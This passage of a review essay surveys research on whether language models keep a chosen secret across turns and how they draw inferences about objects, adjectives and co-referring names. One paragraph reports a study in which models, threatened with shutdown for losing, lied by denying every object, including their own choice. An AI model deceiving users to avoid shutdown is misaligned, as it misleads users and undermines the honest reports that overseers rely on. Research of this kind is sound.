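| 4 | 7 | 1 | 34785, which contradicts 5 of 7 |
| 5 | 6 | 2 | None. It said it had forgotten. |

In the fourth game, only 73685 fitted ChatGPT's first six answers. When the program guessed it, ChatGPT scored the guess +2 instead of +5.

These games are consistent with the host having no number, but they don't prove it. A host that had a number but compared digits badly would also contradict itself, and could end by naming a number inconsistent with most of its scores. Kocakir and Ugurdag cite evidence that models struggle with this kind of scoring, and they didn't play any games in which ChatGPT could see the number. It also isn't public whether the voice product keeps its reasoning between turns. The sample was small, and came from one account on one day in one language (Turkish). The copied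 Hangman conversations are stronger evidence, because a model that has a word doesn't need to calculate anything to confirm it.

### What changes when the system keeps notes

Huang and colleagues conclude that language models lack a basic part of human cognition. But these games arguably test what the system carries from one turn to the next, and provide little evidence about what a model can represent while it processes a text. Someone who lost all memory after each sentence, and had only a transcript containing the words "I've thought of a number", would fail in the same way.

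Shkolnikov's experiment supports this reply, because the models kept to a choice once it was in the context. He repeated his game but added a sentence to the instructions telling the model that its secret choice was option 8. Both models then gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. When he asked for the number listed at the chosen option, they were right in all 160 cases. In another version, he let the model pick an option at random and added that choice to the conversation. Its later answers matched the choice about 99% of the time.

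Baldelli's group tested two systems that had to make their own choice and keep it. One kept all the model's private reasoning, while the other kept a short set of private notes, which the model rewrote in a separate step after every turn. The table shows how often each system passed the test with copied conversations.

| Game and model | No private memory | Private reasoning kept | Private notes kept |
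|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman, GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 94% | 76% |
| Hangman, GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 82% | 98% |
| Hangman, Qwen3 32B | 4% | 94% | 92% |
| Hangman, Qwen3 235B | 12% | 98% | 100% |
| Medical, GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 66% | 70% |
| Medical, GPT-OSS 120B | 26% | 54% | 96% |
| Medical, Qwen3 32B | 12% | 16% | 18% |
| Medical, Qwen3 235B | 14% | 82% | 56% |

Private memory improved the Hangman results so much that its absence must explain most of the failures there. The medical results vary more. Qwen3 32B tended to reveal the illness, which counted as a failure and may be why private memory helped it so little.

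The memory also has to contain the secret word. Four existing memory systems, which store and retrieve what was said earlier in a conversation, passed at most 14% of the Hangman games. Their records contained facts such as which letters the player had guessed, but not the word. The model also has to update its notes. Qwen3 32B passed only 12% of Hangman games when it could choose whether to do so, compared with 92% when the update was automatic.

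Even a reliable record doesn't guarantee truthful answers. In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) had three models write their chosen object in a separate field of every reply, and kept these fields in the conversation history. Under neutral instructions, no model denied every possible object. When the instructions said the model would be shut down if it lost, Qwen3 235B denied every object, including the one it had chosen, in 42% of games and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 27%, while GPT-4o still never did. A secret in the context may also affect other things the model writes. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) tests this by giving a model a secret word, having it write a story, and asking a model to guess the word from the story.

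Research on models' activations provides evidence that they can represent concepts they haven't written down. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by researchers at Anthropic, describes a small set of internal representations that a model can report, control and use in reasoning. This doesn't show that a model can choose an object and keep it in mind without writing anything down. Picking one of ten numbers at random and sticking to it, for example, is a separate ability. The random choice would have to come from sampling a token, so the model couldn't make it without writing one.

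### Consistent answers without a choice

Some tests based on the game twenty questions check only whether the model's answers are consistent with each other. In *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025), for example, the model is asked to pick a word from a fixed list and loses at its first logical contradiction. A model could pass this test without picking a word.

Suppose the possible objects are a red car, a blue car, a red van and a blue van, and the player asks "Is it red?" and then "Is it a car?" An honest host picks one of the four at random before the first question, so each of the four possible pairs of answers comes up a quarter of the time. Another host picks a vehicle at random for each question, from those that fit its earlier answers, and forgets it after answering. Its first answer is yes half the time. Either answer leaves one car and one van, so its second answer is also yes half the time.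 Each pair of answers again comes up a quarter of the time, and the host never contradicts itself. But nothing about this host determined which vehicle it was until it gave the second answer.

Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated Bulls-and-Cows with a host that had a number and a host that didn't. The player needed 5.92 guesses on average against either one, so the results couldn't show which host had a number. They also simulated a host that always gives the answer that rules out the fewest numbers. This host never contradicts itself either, but the player needed 8.37 guesses on average against it, 41% more.

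Copying the conversation can show that a host hasn't chosen. If the player asks about a different vehicle in each of four copies, a host that has chosen one of them will say yes in exactly one copy. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) copied the conversation after each turn of a game and asked the model which of ten numbers it had selected. GPT-4o's yes-or-no answers never contradicted each other, but the number it named changed on 43% of turns and at least once in every game.

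Luo and colleagues interpret this as a drift in the model's internal belief. Shkolnikov objects that there may have been no belief to drift, because the model produced each number only when asked. In his own games, the option the model named also kept changing when it had only been told to choose, but almost never changed when the choice was in the context. Training the model to keep naming the same number isn't enough to create a commitment. When Luo's group trained Qwen 2.5 14B this way, the number changed on 14% of turns instead of 37%, but the model's yes-or-no answers still contained contradictions in every game.

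A host that answers consistently without choosing an object still keeps track of what the conversation has established. In Kamp's notation, "Think of a car" introduces a referent *y* with the condition car(y), and a "yes" to "Is it red?" adds red(y). Neither condition requires a particular car. A model could therefore track the discourse referent correctly without having settled whether the car has two doors or four, even though it would not be playing the game as agreed.

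Kocakir and Ugurdag propose a way to guarantee that a number exists from the start of a guessing game. A separate program draws the number, stores it and publishes a code calculated from the number and some random data. The program also scores each guess, and the model only reports the result. At the end, the program reveals the number and the random data so the player can check that they produce the published code. The number is fixed throughout the game, but the language model has no access to it until the reveal.

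## What a model infers from an object's attributes

To say that Ann's car is red, a model only has to find "red" in the text and link it to the car. A reader who knows that Ann has a red car can also work out things the text doesn't mention. The table gives a test item for each of three kinds of conclusion.

| What the conclusion follows from | Text | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The kind of thing it is | Ann owns a red car. | Does Ann own something with brakes? | Yes |
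| The adjective and noun together | Bob has a toy car. | Could Bob drive it to work? | No |
| Identity | Ann's car is red. It is the car in the garage. | Is there a red car in the garage? | Yes |

Answering the question about brakes draws on general knowledge of cars. The question about the toy car is harder because much of what is usually true of cars isn't true of toy cars. The garage question requires the model to transfer an attribute from one description of an object to another.

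### Three causes of a wrong answer

Suppose Ann owns a car, but a model answers that she owns nothing with brakes. The model may lack the general knowledge that cars have brakes, it may have bound the car to Bob, or it may have both facts and fail to combine them. Two control questions help to distinguish these explanations.

| "Do cars have brakes?" | "What does Ann own?" | "Does Ann own something with brakes?" | Likely failure |
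|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | wrong | general knowledge |
| right | wrong | wrong | binding |
| right | right | wrong | inference |

A right answer needs checking too, because many people own something with brakes and a model could answer yes without using the story. Researchers can prevent this by inventing a kind of object. If the text says that every dax has a glorp, that Ann owns a dax and that Bob owns a wug, the model can work out who has a glorp only from the text.

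### Learning about unfamiliar things from "because" and "although"

*WUGNECTIVES* (Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues, 2025) uses invented words to test whether a model can infer a property from a connective when the text never states it. "Because I love leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes" implies that wugs are leafy vegetables. So does "Although I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes", because "although" only makes sense here if the speaker's dislike counts against wugs. Swapping "love" and "hate" reverses the answer in both cases. Other items use phrases like "such as" to imply that one thing is a kind of another, or words like "before" to put two events in order.

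The researchers wrote 740 sentences covering 41 connectives and put each into 12 differently worded prompts, which made 8,880 items. They tested 17 open models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. Random guessing would be right half the time.

- With causal connectives such as "because", 13 of the 17 models were at least five percentage points above chance. Only one exceeded 75%, a version of Qwen 2.5 14B that had trained on reasoning written by the larger DeepSeek R1.
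- With phrases like "such as", most models were at chance, and the reasoning model scored 82%.
- With "although" and similar connectives, every model was at chance, and many fell below it when "although" opened the sentence.
- The results for the order of events varied a lot. For one group of time connectives, always choosing the event named first would score 92.5%, so a high score there means little.

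As a control, Brubaker and colleagues replaced the invented words with real ones, as in "Because I love fruits, I prefer mangos to kale". A model can use general knowledge to answer whether mangos are fruits. Accuracy rose, and larger models did better than smaller ones, although size had made no clear difference with invented words. The larger models therefore understood this type of question and knew the relevant facts, but they had trouble learning a new fact from the sentence.

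The models did better on the "because" sentences, which contain the same two things and the same preference, so binding errors alone can't explain the failures with "although". The control doesn't rule out such errors, since a model that confused wugs with daxes would also do badly with invented words. Even with real things, accuracy improved least on the "although" sentences. Studies of brain responses cited by Brubaker's group found that people also process connectives like "although" less easily than causal ones. The test shows a weakness in models of up to 14 billion parameters from 2025 or earlier, and the leading models of 2026 are much more capable.

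### What an object's structure implies

In *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in LLMs*, Musker and Pavlick (2024) tested whether models can work out what an object will do from a description of it. They used stories about mops, pencils and whistles from a 2004 psychology experiment. In one, Jane makes something for wiping up water by tying thick cloth to a four-foot stick, and John later presses it against a spill. In an altered version, the stick has plastic bags on the end. Other versions change why Jane made the object, what John wants or what he does with it. They asked the models whether John probably wiped up the water, whether the story shows what a mop is for, and whether "mop" is a suitable name for the object.

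People's answers to the first two questions depend most on what the object is made of and what John does with it. Once they know those things, Jane's reasons make little difference. GPT-4's answers followed the same pattern and had a correlation of 0.88 with people's. GPT-3's best correlation was nearly as high, at 0.81, but its answers often depended more on Jane's reasons than on the materials. Falcon-40B's answers didn't clearly follow the human pattern either.

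The researchers had confirmed that GPT-3 could use words like "mop" competently. A model can therefore use a word competently and still draw poor conclusions about an unusual example of the object. All three models are now obsolete, and the change from GPT-3 to GPT-4 suggests that the weakness was not permanent.

### Whether an event is impossible or only unlikely

Knowing what kind of thing something is also tells a reader what it can't do. A car can't drink coffee, for example, while a person can write parking tickets even if that isn't their job. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, tested whether models make this distinction. They compared the probabilities that models gave to pairs of sentences such as these:

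- The car was given a parking ticket by the explorer.
- The car was given a parking ticket by the brake.

It is unusual for an explorer to give out parking tickets, but impossible for a brake to do so. One test paired sentences like these and counted a model as right if it gave the possible sentence a higher probability. The test covered 35 base models from families including Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, and used 154 sentence pairs in English and 57 in Mandarin.

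Models did well when the possible event was also typical, as when a doctor discovers a cure, and the impossible one involved something unrelated, such as a stamp. They did worst when the possible event involved an unrelated word, like "explorer", and the impossible one a related word, like "brake". Every model was then right half the time or less. None of ten Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, rose above chance on these pairs at any stage of training, and the larger ones tended to get worse as training went on.

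The association between "car" and "brake" that misled the models here could also help them answer correctly that Ann's car has brakes. That answer is therefore weak evidence that a model knows how cars work, because the association alone would be enough to produce it.

However, a sentence's probability measures how likely the sentence is to appear in a text, which isn't the same as whether the event could happen. In *Shades of Zero* (2025), people could tell impossible events from inconceivable ones even though they rated both as having almost no chance of happening. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, therefore looked for information about possibility in the models' activations. They used sets of sentences that differ in one word, such as chilling a drink with ice (probable), snow (improbable), fire (impossible) or yesterday (inconceivable). For each pair of categories,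 they took the activations at the final full stop and calculated an average difference:

v = average of (activation for the more plausible sentence − activation for the less plausible one)

They then classified new pairs by which sentence's activation had the larger dot product with v, meaning that it pointed further in that direction. In models with between 2 and 13 billion parameters, this worked as well as sentence probability or better for every pair of categories they tested. It also worked on sentences from the set Michaelov's group had used, where probabilities pointed the wrong way. (Lepori and colleagues class an event like the brake's parking ticket as inconceivable rather than impossible.)

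For each event, the table shows the share of people who called it possible and two measures from Gemma 2 9B of how possible it is.

| Event | People | From sentence probability | From the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning a car | 100% | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Cleaning a road | 97% | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Cleaning a cloud | 5% | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| Staying awake for five days | 53% | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Staying awake for five years | 5% | 0.60 | 0.25 |

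The models therefore had much of the general knowledge that their word predictions suggested they lacked. Preliminary evidence suggests that they can also use it. When the researchers added the direction for impossible events to the activations of Gemma 2 2B as it completed "Someone fed the child with a", its likely continuations changed from words like "spoon" to words like "song".

### Combining an adjective with a noun

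A red car is both red and a car, so one can find the red cars by taking the things that belong to two sets:

red cars = red things ∩ cars

A model that has bound "red" to the car needs little more to treat it as a "red car", provided it recognises the combination when the two words are far apart. *Do Neural Language Models Compose Concepts the Way Humans Can?* (Rodriguez, Wang and Pylkkanen, 2024) tested this with pairs of sentences. A text can naturally go on to mention "this blue hat" after "The blue color of this hat is lovely", but not after "The blue lamp near this hat is lovely", although "blue" and "hat" are equally far apart in both. A model passed if it gave "hat" in "this blue hat" a higher probability after the first sentence than after the second. Forty people rated how natural the continuations were.

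The control items joined the two words directly in a grammatical phrase or a simple sentence, such as "the blue hats" or "the hat is blue". The table shows the percentage of pairs that people and three of the eight models got right.

| | "the blue hats" (control) | "the hat is blue" (control) | "the blue color of this hat" | "the hat is surely a lovely blue color" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.4 | 97.1 | 89.8 | 95.0 |
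| GPT-2 | 96.0 | 100.0 | 86.0 | 40.0 |
| GPT-2-large | 72.0 | 1.7 | 16.0 | 19.3 |
| RoBERTa | 100.0 | 94.0 | 19.3 | 70.7 |

RoBERTa recognised the blue hat when the text stated the combination directly but usually missed it in "the blue color of this hat". GPT-2-large failed one of the controls, so its low scores in the last two columns are weak evidence about inference. A score of 1.7% is also far below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that something else in the sentences influenced its predictions. All eight models date from 2018 or 2019, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

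Many adjectives, unlike "red", can't be interpreted separately from the noun they modify. If Sara is a talented dancer and also a teacher, it doesn't follow that she is a talented teacher. Similarly, a toy car isn't a real car. *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?* (2025) notes that adjectives like "fake" pose a problem for theories of meaning because one can't simply intersect them with the noun. The same problem arises if a model stores an object's attributes as separate facts. If it stored toy(y) and car(y) for Bob's toy car, it could conclude from car(y) that the toy has an engine.

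In *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?*, Ross, Davidson and Kim (2024) asked models whether, for example, a fake watch is still a watch. People usually say that it is, but that a counterfeit dollar bill isn't a dollar bill. The answer can also depend on the situation. A fake crowd made up of paid actors is arguably still a crowd, but a fake crowd made up of painted dummies isn't.

When a short description determined the answer, Llama 3 70B, Qwen 2 72B and Mixtral did about as well as people. Nearly all the models did as well on adjective-noun combinations that never occurred in a large collection of web text as on common ones, so they probably weren't repeating remembered answers. The larger models did better than a program that reasoned by analogy, for instance by inferring that a fake handbag is a handbag because a fake watch is a watch.

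People often disagree when they aren't given a description, so Ross and colleagues compared the spread of the models' answers with the spread of people's. At best, the two matched for 75% of the 798 combinations. The models had trouble with unusual cases such as "homemade cat", which many people don't consider a cat. Newer models have replaced all the models tested, but the results show that language models can do more than add an adjective to a list of attributes.

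### Two names for one thing

If Ann's car is the car in the garage, then whatever is true of one is true of the other. To make this inference, a model must treat the two descriptions as referring to the same object, not just to similar ones. If Ann's car and the car in the garage were two different red cars, repainting Ann's would not change the color of the other. Lovering and Pavlick, in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, trace this point to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn. In their example, turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris. The conclusion that turtles are slower than Ferraris follows only if "rabbits" means the same thing in both statements.

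However, swapping one name for another doesn't always keep a sentence true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* gives the example of Lois Lane, who believes that Superman can fly but doesn't know that he is her colleague Clark Kent. It seems wrong to conclude that she believes Clark Kent can fly. The same thing can happen with Ann's car if Bob has seen it but doesn't know that it is in the garage.

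| Statement | After swapping the names | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's car is red. | The car in the garage is red. | Yes |
| Bob has touched Ann's car. | Bob has touched the car in the garage. | Yes |
| Bob believes that Ann's car is red. | Bob believes that the car in the garage is red. | No |

Philosophers call a context like "Bob believes that..." *referentially opaque*. A name's *extension* is the thing it refers to, and its *intension* is, roughly, the way it picks that thing out. "Ann's car" and "the car in the garage" have the same extension but different intensions.

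The AI researcher Walid Saba argues in *LLMs' Understanding of Natural Language Revealed* (2024) that neural networks are "purely extensional" and therefore can't handle contexts where swapping two terms for the same thing can make a true sentence false. In one of his examples, a model told that Mary had taught her brother that 7 + 9 = 16 concluded that she had taught him that 7 + 9 = √256. In *Reinterpreting 'the Company a Word Keeps'* (2024), every model he tested accepted replacing "the capital of Spain" with "Madrid" in a sentence about Maria's thoughts, which made the sentence say that Maria thinks Madrid was not always Madrid. He had concluded in *Stochastic LLMs do not Understand Language* (2023) that networks of this kind "will always fail" in such cases.

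The examples show real mistakes, but they don't show that models always make them. Saba reasons that networks can only process numbers, and that numbers capture only what a phrase refers to. But a language model receives the words themselves, and "Madrid" and "the capital of Spain" produce different vectors, so the design doesn't force a model to replace both with the same city.

Some of the answers Saba counts as errors are also reasonable. In one case, the model is given that John knows Maria and that Maria is a talented dancer, and it concludes that John knows a talented dancer. Saba objects that John may not know she is talented. But in ordinary English, someone can know a dancer without knowing that she dances, just as Bob can touch the car in the garage without knowing that it is there.

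### Testing the claim

*Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (Wu, Merrill and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-2-XL and BERT-large on opaque contexts, where swapping two names for the same thing can change a sentence's meaning. For example, a woman may want to meet her neighbour Yuri Gagarin without wanting to meet the first person in space, if she doesn't know that he went there. Other sentences keep their meaning after a swap, as when "He speaks Lao" becomes "He speaks the official language of Laos". To control for general knowledge, the study used only pairs of names that the model could link, such as "Yuri Gagarin" and "the first person in space". It then trained a probe to tell from the model's activations whether swapping the names changed a sentence's meaning.

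The probe was right 100% of the time on simple sentences, but it could do this just by recognising verbs like "want". The researchers therefore joined the two kinds of sentence, as in "He speaks Lao and she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin", and swapped the names in only one half. The same verbs now appeared whether or not the meaning changed. Accuracy fell to 50.4% for GPT-2-XL and 51.0% for BERT-large, about the same as guessing. This supports Saba's observation for two models from around 2019, but not his claim about all networks. Further experiments by Wu's group suggested that models could learn the distinction with additional training on meaning.

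Other evidence counts against the idea that models represent only the extensions of names (the objects they refer to). *A Type Theory of Sense* (2026) reports that an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, usually agreed that two classical names referred to the same object. But it didn't apply what it knew about the object under one name when given the other, and it made up facts about "Phosphorus", an ancient name for Venus. A purely extensional system would have made the opposite mistake of treating the names as interchangeable everywhere.

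*Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength* (2026) compared two tasks, writing a formula for a description of a person and identifying the person described. The descriptions were based on people's relationships to others. Models did 15.2% worse on average at identifying the person than at writing the formula, while humans did 11.7% better. A reasoning model had a much smaller gap than a comparable standard model.

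Models can also keep what someone believes separate from what is true. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) tested models with 7 billion parameters on texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." It found that one part of the activations holds a colour without marking it as believed or real. Another part, at the end of the question, selects whether the model answers with the believed colour or the real one. Changing this second part could switch an answer from Anna's belief to the facts without bringing in a colour from another text.

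In a related task, the model had to infer what a character believes from what she saw. Three models with 3 billion parameters failed to do this reliably, three with 7 billion succeeded, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no errors. A model would need to keep a character's beliefs separate in this way to represent Bob's beliefs about Ann's car. But the cup has only one name in these texts, so the results don't show whether a model would wrongly replace "Ann's car" with "the car in the garage".

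General knowledge can still interfere when a model reports what a user believes. Earlier research by Mirac Suzgun and colleagues found that models often fail to acknowledge a user's stated belief when it is false. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (2026) tests this with 18 verbs and with instructions that require, allow or forbid fact-checking. It describes the error as the model checking the claim and overriding the user's stated belief. A model that makes this error may correctly represent what the user believes but respond about whether the claim is true.

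None of these 2026 studies tested that year's leading models on Saba's substitutions. A fair test would need two versions of the story about the garage. In one, Bob doesn't know that Ann's car is there, so swapping the names inside his belief is a mistake. In the other, Ann has shown him the car in the garage, so the swap is fine. A model that never swaps names after "believes" would pass the first version and fail the second.
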